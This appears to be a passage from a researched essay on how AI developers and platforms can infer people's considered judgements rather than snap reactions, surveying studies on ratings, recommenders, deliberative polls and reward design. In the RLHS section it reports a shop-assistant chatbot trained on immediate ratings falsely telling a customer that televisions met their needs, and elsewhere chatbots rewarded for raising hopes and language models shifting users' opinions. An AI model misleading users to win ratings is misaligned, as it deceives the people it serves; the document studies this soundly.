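Raters have a similar reason to appear reflective, because people think better of those who deliberate. Wim De Neys and Matthieu Raoelison tested this in 13 studies published in 2025, which produced the finding mentioned earlier that people favour deliberate reasoners even over equally accurate intuitive ones. *Folk Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a version of the paper under another title, reports a total sample of 3,066.

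*Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* (Dolan, 2025) describes a series of studies. In most of them, people read short descriptions of someone who solved complex problems either by intuition or by careful thought, then rated that person's intelligence and trustworthiness. They preferred the careful thinker even when the wording made intuition sound efficient, and participants in France and India showed the same preference. People also preferred to bet on the careful thinker when they could win money. They still favoured careful thought when they had only a few seconds to answer or had to hold a pattern in memory, so the admiration for slow thinking seems to be a snap reaction itself.

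Two of the 13 studies used ChatGPT instead of people, and its ratings followed the same pattern. A company that used a language model to grade the thoughtfulness of raters' explanations might therefore reward raters who only sound careful.

None of these studies tested whether people exaggerate how much they reflect. But a rater who wants to seem intelligent and keep getting work has a motive to write "after weighing both answers carefully" about a five-second pick. The 13 studies covered only problems with objective answers. On personal questions, people may have a motive to understate how much they reflected. Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) found in *Deciding to be authentic* that people favour intuition when authenticity matters. Someone explaining a choice of wedding reading might prefer to say "it just felt right", even after agonising over it for a week.

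### How to check a record

Researchers can check whether a person's stated reason is the real one only indirectly, by testing what should follow if it is.

One test is whether the verdict persists when researchers ask the same question some weeks later, in private and without showing the person their earlier answer. Someone who agreed with a group to avoid conflict or earn a bonus has little reason to keep agreeing once the group is gone. The researchers also need to know how often verdicts change without discussion. If 15% of undiscussed verdicts change, but 40% of those that followed a discussion revert to the answer given beforehand, many of the agreements were probably shallow. Persistence is still limited evidence, because a settled snap reaction also persists, and a preference created by the first round of questions may too.

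A stated reason should also predict new choices. Suppose a rater says they picked an answer because it was accurate, but it was also the longer of the two. A preference for accuracy and a preference for length may predict the same pick on most pairs, so the informative pairs are those where the shorter answer is more accurate. If the rater picks the accurate answer in 34 of 40 such pairs, the stated reason predicts their choices well. If they pick the longer answer in 34, accuracy probably didn't drive the original choice.

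The rater may still endorse accuracy, just as many people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment stood by rules they had broken. Researchers who want to know what a rater endorses should therefore repeat the test, giving the rater the relevant facts and plenty of time. A standard that predicts these slower picks but not the quick ones is a good candidate for a criterion the rater endorses but doesn't always live up to.

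The last test is whether the person later recognises the standard as their own. Showing them a summary and asking if it is right is not enough, because people in the moral survey did not object to about half of the reversed statements. Suppose a summary has a 50% chance of being accurate, and the person would always accept an accurate summary but would also accept a false one half the time. Their acceptance would raise the chance that the summary is accurate to only 67%.

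A harder version mixes the real summary with several false ones, such as its opposite and another rater's standard, and asks the person to find their own. The researchers should reword all the summaries so that people can't succeed just by remembering a phrase. They should also ask separately whether the person *wants* new cases judged by that standard. A rater might recognise "prefers whichever answer compliments the user" as an accurate description of their picks but not want a chatbot trained on it.

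## Can considered judgements be predicted from quick ones?

Giving raters the facts, plenty of time and a look at their earlier verdicts costs far more than collecting clicks. But a company might only need to do this for a small sample if a learning algorithm could use that sample to learn how considered judgements differ from quick ones, and then predict the remaining considered judgements. The few direct attempts have gone badly so far. Other researchers have looked for signs of more careful judgement in data that platforms already have, such as ratings, return visits and survey answers.

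### Many quick answers and a few slow ones

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) proposed collecting many quick judgements and a few slow ones, then training a model to predict the slow ones. Their example was a student looking for video lectures. Clicks and likes mostly show which lectures look good at first glance, but the student would rather know what someone thought after checking the lecturer's sources. Collecting millions of such careful judgements is impractical, whereas video sites already have vast numbers of quick reactions.

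Whether the mixture is worth buying depends on how closely quick and slow answers agree. Suppose a company wants to estimate people's average verdict after reflection. It gets slow answers from n people chosen at random, and quick answers from a larger group of N people that includes them. Survey statisticians call this double sampling, and the variance of the estimate is proportional to

(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N

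where ρ is the correlation between quick and slow answers. Say a slow answer costs 60 times as much as a quick one, and the budget would pay for 100 slow answers. The company could instead buy 80 slow answers and 1,200 quick ones. If ρ is 0.7, the mixture is as precise as 147 slow answers. If ρ is 0.2, it is only as precise as 83, and the company should have bought slow answers alone.

Evans and Stuhlmüller's team tested the idea with two tasks in which people gave the probability that a statement was true, then revised it twice. In the first task, people judged statements such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg" without looking anything up. They had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 to revise it, and another 180 to revise it again. In the second task, people could use a search engine to judge claims by US politicians and journalists, and the three periods were 30, 90 and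 360 seconds. The team collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people, mostly volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities.

The researchers then hid some of the slow answers and tried to predict them. They measured error as the average squared difference between the predicted and actual probabilities, so predicting 50% for someone who answered 90% gives an error of 0.4², or 0.16. They repeated the test after removing most of the slow answers from the training data, so that only about 3% of the cases still had them.

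| Method | Political claims, all slow training answers | Political claims, few | Estimates, all slow training answers | Estimates, few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Matching similar people and questions, as film sites do | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the same question | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
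| Average answer, given whether the statement is true | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

The best method cut the error by 29% for the estimates and 10% for the political claims. In percentage points, the typical miss fell from 37 to 31 for the estimates and from 37 to 35 for the political claims. The neural network barely improved on guessing 50%.

The regression did best or close to best without taking into account who was answering, so it was predicting what people in general would conclude about a question. The researchers had also hidden the person's own quick answer to the same question in 80% of the test cases. The table therefore gives little evidence about whether one person's first reaction predicts that person's considered view.

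Evans and colleagues called their dataset inadequate. Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer, so real differences between people were hard to tell from noise. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the models could not learn to tell from a question's wording whether it was hard.

They recommended tasks in which answers improve gradually with extra work, more answers from each person, and questions without an objective answer. They had tried one such question, asking researchers how useful a paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. Ought, which ran the project with researchers at Oxford, lists the data-collection app as discontinued on its page *Predicting Slow Judgments*.

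### Predicting views after deliberation

Language models have since removed one of those obstacles, because they can read a question, the arguments on each side and a description of the person answering. Researchers can test the models' predictions against deliberative polls. The organisers of such a poll survey a cross-section of the public, give the participants balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again.

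Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used a 2019 poll of 526 American voters called America in One Room. They gave language models 13 facts about a participant, such as age, party and income, and had them answer as that person before and after reading balanced briefings. On five questions about supporters of the other party, with answers from 0 to 10, real participants became slightly less hostile:

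| | Change in hostility | Distance from the real change |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | |
| A forecast of no change | 0 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |

All five models did worse than a forecast that nobody would change their judgement. DeepSeek V3 came close to that forecast only because its answers hardly changed.

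When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content triggers the models' different errors. But the result also suggests that putting almost any text before the questions can shift a model's answers by more than a real deliberation shifted people's. The voters' views may have softened because they met and talked with opponents, whereas the models in the main test only read.

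In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) also simulated the discussion, using a 2017 South Korean poll about whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. For each of six models, they created 498 simulated citizens from real survey records, had them read short summaries of both sides' arguments, and put them in groups of six to debate.

Among real participants who took a side, 57.0% wanted to resume construction at the start, 59.3% after the presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. Among the simulated citizens, initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After the debates, a majority wanted to halt construction in all six models' simulations. Each model correctly stated the panel's recommendation when asked directly, so a lack of knowledge about the real outcome does not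 explain the difference.

Most of the movement didn't depend on discussion, either. When simulated citizens saw only their own earlier statements, the final shares were within 9 points of those from the debates. Giving each one the real respondent's first answer brought the totals closer to the panel's, but mostly because the models stuck to the side they were given. Jang and colleagues note that their debates were much simpler than the real event, which had experts and moderators. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning, so a fuller simulation might do better.

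Neither test directly measures whether a learner could predict a person's considered judgements from their quick ones. Wali and Tayyab never gave the models a participant's first answers, and Jang and colleagues could compare only totals because the organisers released no individual answers from the later surveys. A direct test would give a model someone's quick answers to questions of value and score its predictions against that person's considered answers to the same questions. A useful model would also identify when people change their minds. It would have to beat the simple rule that they never do, which predicted the final choice about five times in six when students divided money with a stranger.

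The before-and-after poll results in *DeliberationBench* (2026) would also suit this question, although the paper uses them to judge how chatbots influence users. They come from four large American polls on democratic reform, climate and energy, and AI.

### Comparing ratings with choices

People may already think harder about some of the things they do on a platform than about others. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, assume that this is true of rating a film compared with choosing one. In their model, each item has two values for a user: *enrichment*, u, which is what the user really wants to get out of it, and *temptation*, v, which is its immediate pull. Choices and ratings mix the two in different proportions:

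choice score = c × u + (1 − c) × v

rating score = f × u + (1 − f) × v

The user picks the available option with the highest choice score and gives higher ratings to items with higher rating scores. The key assumption is that f is greater than c, so enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices.

Take a documentary and a prank video, with c = 0.25 and f = 0.75:

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
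|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Prank video | 3 | 9 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

The user picks the prank video but rates the documentary higher. A learner that had both scores and both weights could calculate enrichment from them. With these weights, enrichment is (3 × rating score − choice score)/2, which gives (19.5 − 3.5)/2 = 8 for the documentary and (13.5 − 7.5)/2 = 3 for the prank video.

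The scores alone don't show which value is which. If the two value columns were swapped, with c at 0.75 and f at 0.25, every score in the table would stay the same, but the documentary would be the tempting item and the prank video the enriching one. Only the assumption that f exceeds c rules this out. That assumption would be wrong for someone who plans their viewing carefully but rates it hastily, and the learner would then serve that person's impulses, mistaking them for what the person finds enriching.

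The ranking also depends on the exact weights. Suppose a thriller has a choice score of 9 and a rating score of 7. With the weights above, its enrichment is 6, well below the documentary's 8. If ratings reflect enrichment alone (f = 1), enrichment equals the rating score, so the thriller ranks higher, with 7 to the documentary's 6.5. The estimates also become more sensitive to errors in the scores when c and f are close together. An error of 0.1 in a rating score changes the estimated enrichment by 0.15 with the original weights, but by 0.55 if c is 0.45 and f is 0.55.

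People may ignore a recommendation even if it would enrich them. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix, sent it back unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. Their recommender therefore also estimates how likely the user is to accept a suggestion and what the user would do otherwise. If the user has a 20% chance of watching the documentary, worth 8, and the alternative is worth 2, the expected enrichment is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2. A thriller worth 6 with a 70% chance gives 4.8, so the recommender would suggest the thriller.

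Anwar and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. It beat one recommender that used only ratings and another that used only clicks. But MovieLens doesn't record which films people saw recommended and chose, so the researchers simulated those choices from the dates of the ratings. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. They fitted their model to this data, then simulated 50 rounds of viewing, treating the fitted model as the truth. The comparison therefore used simulated viewers whose behaviour matched the method's assumptions, and no real viewer reported being better off.

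### Return visits

A person who enjoyed an hour of prank videos may open the app again that evening, while one who learned to fix a bicycle may remember it next month. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use this difference in timing to separate impulse from usefulness. In their model, every visit raises the chance of another visit through two effects that fade at different speeds:

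boost after time t = α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

The first term is the pull of impulse and the second is the effect of having found the visit useful. Each α is the number of extra visits that the effect eventually produces, and each β is how fast it fades. The researchers' simulations mostly used β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. If time is in days and each effect eventually produces a quarter of a visit, the boosts, in visits per day, are:

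| Days since the visit | Boost from impulse | Boost from usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.03 |

A user's return within the hour is little evidence that the last visit was useful, but a return two days later is better evidence. A learner can estimate which kinds of content produce the lasting effect by comparing returns after each kind. Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data would uniquely determine both the short-lived and the lasting effects if they fade at different rates, the content is varied enough, and what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before. Real recommenders often break the last condition because they update after each visit.

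The researchers tested the method only on simulated users. It recovered the two sets of preferences when the fading rates were far apart, but the errors were very large when the rates were equal. It also needs a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each for a single simulated user, and a real person visiting ten times a day would take about 280 years to make that many visits. They suggest that platforms could pool data from similar users.

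*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that Facebook removed many of its quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. These effects took months to appear, so a learner that looked only a few days ahead would have missed them.

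People can also keep using something out of compulsion. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of their model, so a learner would treat a gambler's steady return to a betting site as a sign that the site is useful. A learner could also underrate a complete answer to a tax question, because the person who got it may have no reason to come back until next year.

### The "See less often" button

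A platform can start from one action whose meaning seems clear, instead of inferring satisfaction from timing. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) did this for Twitter notifications in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, using data on millions of users. They assumed that anyone who pressed "See less often" did not value the notification, and used the button as an *anchor* to work out what clicks, replies and other actions meant.

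As a simplified example, suppose users who don't value a notification press the button 4% of the time, and those who do value it never press it. If 4 of the 400 people who watched a linked video press the button, about 100 of them didn't value the notification, because 4% of 100 is 4. The other 300 or so did, so someone who watches the video has about a 75% chance of valuing the notification.

This goes wrong if the 4% isn't the same for everyone. People often open something to find out whether they want it, and only then press the button. Suppose people who dislike the notification press the button 8% of the time once they have watched the video. Then 8 of the 400 will press it, and a learner that assumes 4% will estimate that 200 of them disliked the notification, when only 100 did.

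Milli and colleagues ran into this problem. Their model started from a 50% chance that a user valued a notification. Without a link in the model between opening a notification and pressing the button, a click on the notification lowered that chance to 32%. Once they added the link, a click raised it to 65%. In the full model, the chance was 93% after a reply and 95% after the user stayed on the tweet for more than 12 seconds.

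The method needs three assumptions about the anchor. Pressing the button must provide evidence about value whatever else the user did, and it must not influence the user's other actions. Once someone has pressed it, their earlier clicks must add no further information about value. To fill in the remaining numbers, the researchers assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen. They judged the result mainly by whether the figures looked reasonable, and did not compare them with users' own opinions. The 93% figure for replies is doubtful because, in a later audit of X by Epstein and colleagues, people often seemed to reply in order to object.

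Pressing a button can be a snap reaction too. A user may press it on an accurate but unwelcome correction and never on flattering posts they would regret on reflection. With the button as the anchor, "value" then means the absence of irritation. Milli and colleagues accept that the choice of anchor gives "value" its meaning, so a platform that wanted considered judgements would need an anchor that people use only after consideration.

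### Surveys about single posts

Many platforms also ask a small random sample of users a question about one post, such as whether it was worth their time, then train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. This is close to what Evans and Stuhlmüller's team proposed, with survey answers as the scarcer and somewhat slower judgements. Cunningham and colleagues report on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, five of which already used such surveys. Because the platform chooses whom to ask, the answers don't come only from users who volunteer feedback, whereas on most platforms at most a few per cent of users use the controls over what they see.

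One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. That accounts for only 4% of the variation, so the prediction for any one person and post is nearly useless. The predictions can still improve a feed, because if they and the answers follow a bell curve, showing the top tenth of posts by prediction would raise the average answer by about 0.35 standard deviations. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

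People's answers depend much on the question. Workshop participants had often found large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" They had also struggled to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once offered "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding" as four of its five options.

A platform can also pick the wording that gives the answers it wants. According to Cunningham and colleagues, former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A question chosen for that reason is weak evidence of what users think, though it may have been a sensible way to find misinformation.

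A survey doesn't guarantee reflection either, because it interrupts someone who is scrolling and may tap an answer within a second. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with users staying longer, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. The method assumes that a brief question makes people judge a post by standards they would endorse. A platform could check this by asking some of the same people again with more time and information.

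### The value or the surface feature

Even with a perfect set of considered verdicts, a learner would still have to infer the standard behind them, which is hard when accuracy always comes with another feature, such as length or plainness.

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested which way language models lean in such cases. Their test works like this:

1. The model sees 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. In every case the user picks an option that combines one value with one surface feature, such as avoiding harm and formal language, over an option that combines another value with the opposite feature, such as justice and informal language.
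2. The researchers then swap the features, so that the new options are avoiding harm in informal language and justice in formal language.
3. The model predicts which one the user would pick.

A model scores 1 if it always follows the value and 0 if it always follows the surface feature. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 averaged 0.30, and all scored below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Seeing 40 examples instead of 5 made no real difference, which makes sense because every example fits both explanations equally well. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall.

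Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because they often focused on the surface features. Telling them explicitly to follow the underlying value raised it only to 0.33. When the researchers told the models which values the options represented, the models matched options to values accurately, so their difficulty seems to be inferring the value from the examples.

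A low score can reflect reasonable predictions, because the examples don't show whether the user cares about avoiding harm or about formal language, and some people do care about formal language. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction, and that features and values are rarely so perfectly linked in real life. When they checked with people that the options represented the intended values, participants who knew a user's preferred value predicted the matching choice 91% of the time. That figure can't be compared with the models' 0.30, because the participants didn't have to infer the value from a list of choices.

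The result still matters for a company that trains on considered verdicts. If the accurate answers its raters see are mostly plain and the mistaken ones mostly warm, a learner with the same bias would come to favour plain answers, even when they are wrong. The company could prevent this by also collecting considered verdicts on pairs where the accurate answer is the warm one.

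## Can a system prompt people to reflect before it learns from them?

A company that can't predict considered judgements from quick ones can try to collect better judgements. It can ask people to explain themselves, show them what their choices lead to, train them, or let them state a standard in their own words. These methods all make the data easier to learn from, but they don't always bring it closer to what people endorse.

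### A conversation about respect

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that talks with one person about one value, then uses the conversation as that person's reward model. In their first study the value was respect. People watched clips of a simple game in which four characters each own an orchard on a six-by-six grid. A blue character earns points for picking apples and nothing for collecting garbage, and people judged whether it behaved respectfully. The system works like this:

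1. It sorts a large pool of clips into groups of similar ones and shows the person the most typical clip from each group, so that a few examples cover many kinds of behaviour.
2. The person says whether the blue character was respectful, and why.
3. A language model guesses which features the person is going by and suggests others. In an example from Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, it guesses that staying in one's own orchard matters. It then suggests considering whether the character picks up garbage or steals apples.
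4. The person responds to the guess and the suggestions. Anyone whose view has changed can go back and explain the first clips again.
5. The system searches a second pool for the clip it is least sure about and asks about that one. If it gives "respectful" a 55% chance and "disrespectful" 45%, its uncertainty is 1 − |0.55 − 0.45| = 0.9. For a 95–5 split, the uncertainty is only 0.1.

To judge a new clip, the language model reads the whole conversation and picks the more probable label.

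In the first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo spent about 16 minutes on the conversation and then labelled 50 clips. In the second, nine people did the same with dilemmas about whom a driverless car should endanger. The researchers compared the system's predictions with those of a version that received explained examples but skipped the reflective exchange, and with ordinary neural networks:

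| Accuracy | Respect | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Explained examples only | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

(Guessing gets 50% in the first column, which weights the two labels equally.)

People's ideas of respect varied widely. Participants used 12 different features in total, and only two of them used the same set, which helps explain why the network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing. They agreed more about the driverless cars. Labelling 30 of those dilemmas takes about seven minutes at the participants' average pace, and a network trained on those labels beat an 18-minute conversation by 14 points.

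The gain over explained examples is real in the first study but less certain in the second, where it could be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. Neither study shows that reflection caused the gain. People may have changed their standards during the exchange, or their replies may have given the language model a fuller description of standards they already had. Only seven of the 21 people in the first study, and one of the nine in the second, explained the examples again.

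Everyone also labelled the test clips after the conversation, so there are no labels from people who hadn't reflected. If the suggestion about garbage led someone to start caring about it, the system would predict that person's labels well partly because it had given them the idea. The labels were fairly quick, at about 16 seconds each, and the researchers didn't test whether people still agreed with them later.

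### Judging after the consequences

A rater who judges a chatbot's advice at the end of a conversation has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Training on such ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for raising people's hopes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating the consequences before asking for the rating. A language model predicts what the user would probably do, then predicts the outcome without relying on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

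They tested this with chatbots that worked as shop assistants. The chatbot could see the specifications of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. In training, another language model played both the customer and the rater. One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and another from ratings given once the customer knew whether the purchase met their needs. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K television, but none of the three qualified. The first version said that two did, while the second correctly said that none did.

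Then 200 people each interacted with one of the two versions. They rated it out of five before and after learning how their purchase turned out. Buyers could return the item.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings of the two versions were nearly the same, even though one misled people far more often. This is good evidence that later ratings can correct earlier ones. But people gained information between the two ratings, so the study doesn't show that the first ratings were snap reactions. A customer who had thought for an hour would still not have known the television's resolution. The researchers also told people what to look for, so nobody had to work out what they valued.

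Hindsight can also distort judgement. Someone who buys sensible travel insurance and has an uneventful holiday may wish they had kept the money. Showing raters several possible outcomes would help with that, but deciding which consequences to simulate is harder. For the question about the Great Wall, a developer could simulate the user repeating the mistake at dinner and being embarrassed, which would favour the plain correction, or simulate the user feeling snubbed and never asking about space again. Both are plausible, and a rater who sees only one is likely to be swayed by it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long and complicated chains of consequences.

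### Teaching raters to fit the model

Value inference goes wrong when the learner has a false model of how people choose. Researchers usually try to improve the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to change how people choose.

The study used a driving game in which each move costs a point, each coin earns one and reaching the goal earns 50. People chose between two clips of the vehicle, and the learner had to infer the point values from their choices. It could assume that people add up the points in each clip, or that they compare each clip with the best possible play. Suppose one clip shows three moves away from the goal that collect two coins, and the other shows three moves towards the goal and no coins. The first clip scores −1 and the second −3, so someone adding up points prefers the first. But the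 detour adds six moves to the trip and earns only two coins, which is four points worse than the best play. Someone judging the quality of the driving therefore prefers the second.

The researchers tried to move people towards one rule or the other, and compared them with people they had left alone:

| Change | People per group | Adding up points | Comparing with best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant score beside each clip | 39–43 | Closer | Closer |
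| Train people to use the rule | 10 | Closer | Closer |
| Train them in one game, test them in another | 10 | Closer | No clear change |
| Change only the question | 9 | Closer | Slightly closer, perhaps by chance |

The researchers normally asked, "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to add up points, they asked instead which path had "better immediate outcomes". To encourage the other rule, they asked which path "reflects better decision-making". In a version of the game with random teleports, they asked which path people would prefer "to start with", but this wording moved people significantly towards a rule the researchers had not intended. The training that failed to carry over to a new game seems to have tired people, since those who learned the harder rule reported more trouble concentrating.

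None of this shows that the judgements became more endorsed. In the experiment with two games, untrained people fitted the best-play rule better than trained people fitted the points rule. Training people to add up points therefore made them follow a rule that described their ordinary judgement less well. More regular answers also did not always help the learner. People trained in the same game followed the points rule more closely, but the goals the learner inferred from them led to good play less often than those it inferred from untrained people.

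In the driving game, the researchers had taught everyone what each coin and move was worth, so they could check whether the learner recovered the right answer. Most questions of value don't allow this check, because nobody can tell a rater the correct value of, say, warmth in a chatbot. If a company trained its raters to deduct a point for every compliment, they would become consistent, but the learner would recover the company's rule. To find out whether the raters agree with the rule, the company would have to let them decline it, as Nielsen and Rehbeck let people decline rules for choosing lotteries.

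### Telling a feed what to show

People can also state a standard directly. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users type requests such as "I want to see respectful posts with a different perspective than mine" and added them to a recommender's usual formula:

score = usual score + w × fit with the request

The usual score comes mostly from behaviour, and w sets how much the request counts. A large language model would be far too slow to check every item in a catalogue against every request, so the researchers had the model judge how well a large sample of films matched invented requests, then trained a faster system to imitate its judgements.

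Carroll and colleagues tested typed requests with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each person spent eight minutes with typed requests and filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the filters alone. With requests available, people found it much easier to express what they wanted (6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2) and were more satisfied with the recommendations (5.7, compared with 4.9). They marked a similar share of films as interesting, 16% with requests and 14% without. But they gave these ratings before watching any of the films, and the researchers note that Letterboxd users tend to be film enthusiasts.

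A typed request can be as hasty as a click. One participant wrote only "Find older movies I would like." But another began with a detailed request, then realised that she didn't want to get exactly what she wanted, and saw value in being deliberately vaguer. This looks like a small case of reflection, since she reconsidered a standard after putting it into words.

Requests are most useful as evidence of endorsed criteria when they restrict what a person will see later. The researchers give the example of a user who asks for no political content after 8pm. Like the pantry owner who buys only small bags of Doritos, this user expects to be tempted and chooses in advance.

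The system still has to interpret the words. If someone asks for "respectful" posts, it will apply a language model's definition of respect. Hardly any two of the 21 people who discussed the orchard game defined respect the same way, so a one-line request would often need follow-up questions.

### Voting on which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, collected standards in more detail. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and asked them how a chatbot should respond to one of three difficult messages. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do.

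A chatbot interviewed each person. If someone began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asked what they paid attention to when making such choices themselves. It summarised their answers on a "values card", which they could edit. One card might describe helping the girl find people with more life experience, and another might describe helping her make her own choice without imposing an agenda. A language model then wrote stories about someone who moves from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser.

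Value A counts as wiser than value B in a given context if someone who learns to choose by A no longer needs B, because A makes clear what mattered about B or balances it with something else. When most voters agreed that one value was wiser than another, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. To choose the leading values, they used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, so an arrow from a highly ranked value raises a value's rank more than an arrow from a low-ranked one.

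This comes closer than ratings to recording endorsed criteria, because people say which standard should apply to a kind of case. The process also recorded contexts, so two standards could both be kept if they suited different situations. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought their own value was placed fairly on the graph. But people's approval of a summary is only modest evidence that it is accurate, as the altered moral surveys showed.

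The stories are a bigger worry, because the researchers had the language model write them so that each change would look like a gain in wisdom. They say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. One way to test this would be to write every story in both directions. If 70% of people say that moving from independence to guidance made someone wiser, and 70% of another group say the same about moving from guidance to independence, the votes mostly reflect how the stories were written.

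The graph also describes what a group thinks. A person whose value lost the vote may still endorse it, so a learner meant to serve that person should keep the original card.

### Reflection as a written instruction

A developer can tell a model to aim at people's reflective judgements without collecting them. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, does this for the one question of how much users should come to depend on the model. As of June 2026, it said that "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". A user who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so simply supplying it is fine. It might not be fine if the user had mentioned wanting to become a better programmer.

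The document also tells Claude to consider a user's immediate desires, the goals behind them, unstated standards, and long-term wellbeing. It warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants and tells Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. Anthropic says that it uses the constitution in training and that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour, although the model may not always follow it.

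Telling a model to follow what a person would endorse on reflection makes the target explicit, which training a reward model on thumbs-up ratings does not. But the model still has to guess what that person would endorse, usually from a short conversation, and language models did badly when researchers had them predict how deliberation would change voters' views. A model can guess better by asking, "Do you want to learn how this works, or do you just need it done?" The answer may also be a snap reaction, but the model will have better evidence than if it hadn't asked.

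### When the guide steers

The main objection to prompting reflection is that whoever guides it can influence its conclusions. The orchard study shows some sign of this. In interviews, several of the 21 participants said the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider or revise their idea of respect. Blair and colleagues treat this as a benefit, and it may well be one, but the interviews are also consistent with the system having persuaded participants to accept the idea of respect implied by its suggestions.

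Experiments show that language models can shift opinions. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that favoured one side moved towards that side, both in what they wrote and in a survey afterwards. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

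However, no way of asking is neutral. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that asking people for their preferences always helps to form them, so developers should limit and monitor this influence because they can't avoid it. Even thumbs-up buttons steer people. Some influence is good, such as telling the rater that the Great Wall is invisible from the Moon, which changes their verdict for a good reason. The worry is that a different, equally fair guide would have led the same person to a different standard.

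Developers can test for that by varying the guide. Suppose 100 people who discuss respect get the suggestion about garbage, and another 100 get the one about stealing apples. When they judge the clips afterwards, 60% of the first group and 20% of the second count garbage, so the choice of suggestion made a difference of 40 points. The developers then show everyone both suggestions, wait a month, and ask again without the system. If about half of each group now counts garbage, the first suggestion only raised a consideration that the second group would also have accepted. If the gap is still 40 points, the standard depends on which suggestion people saw first, and the learner should not report either version as the one they really hold.

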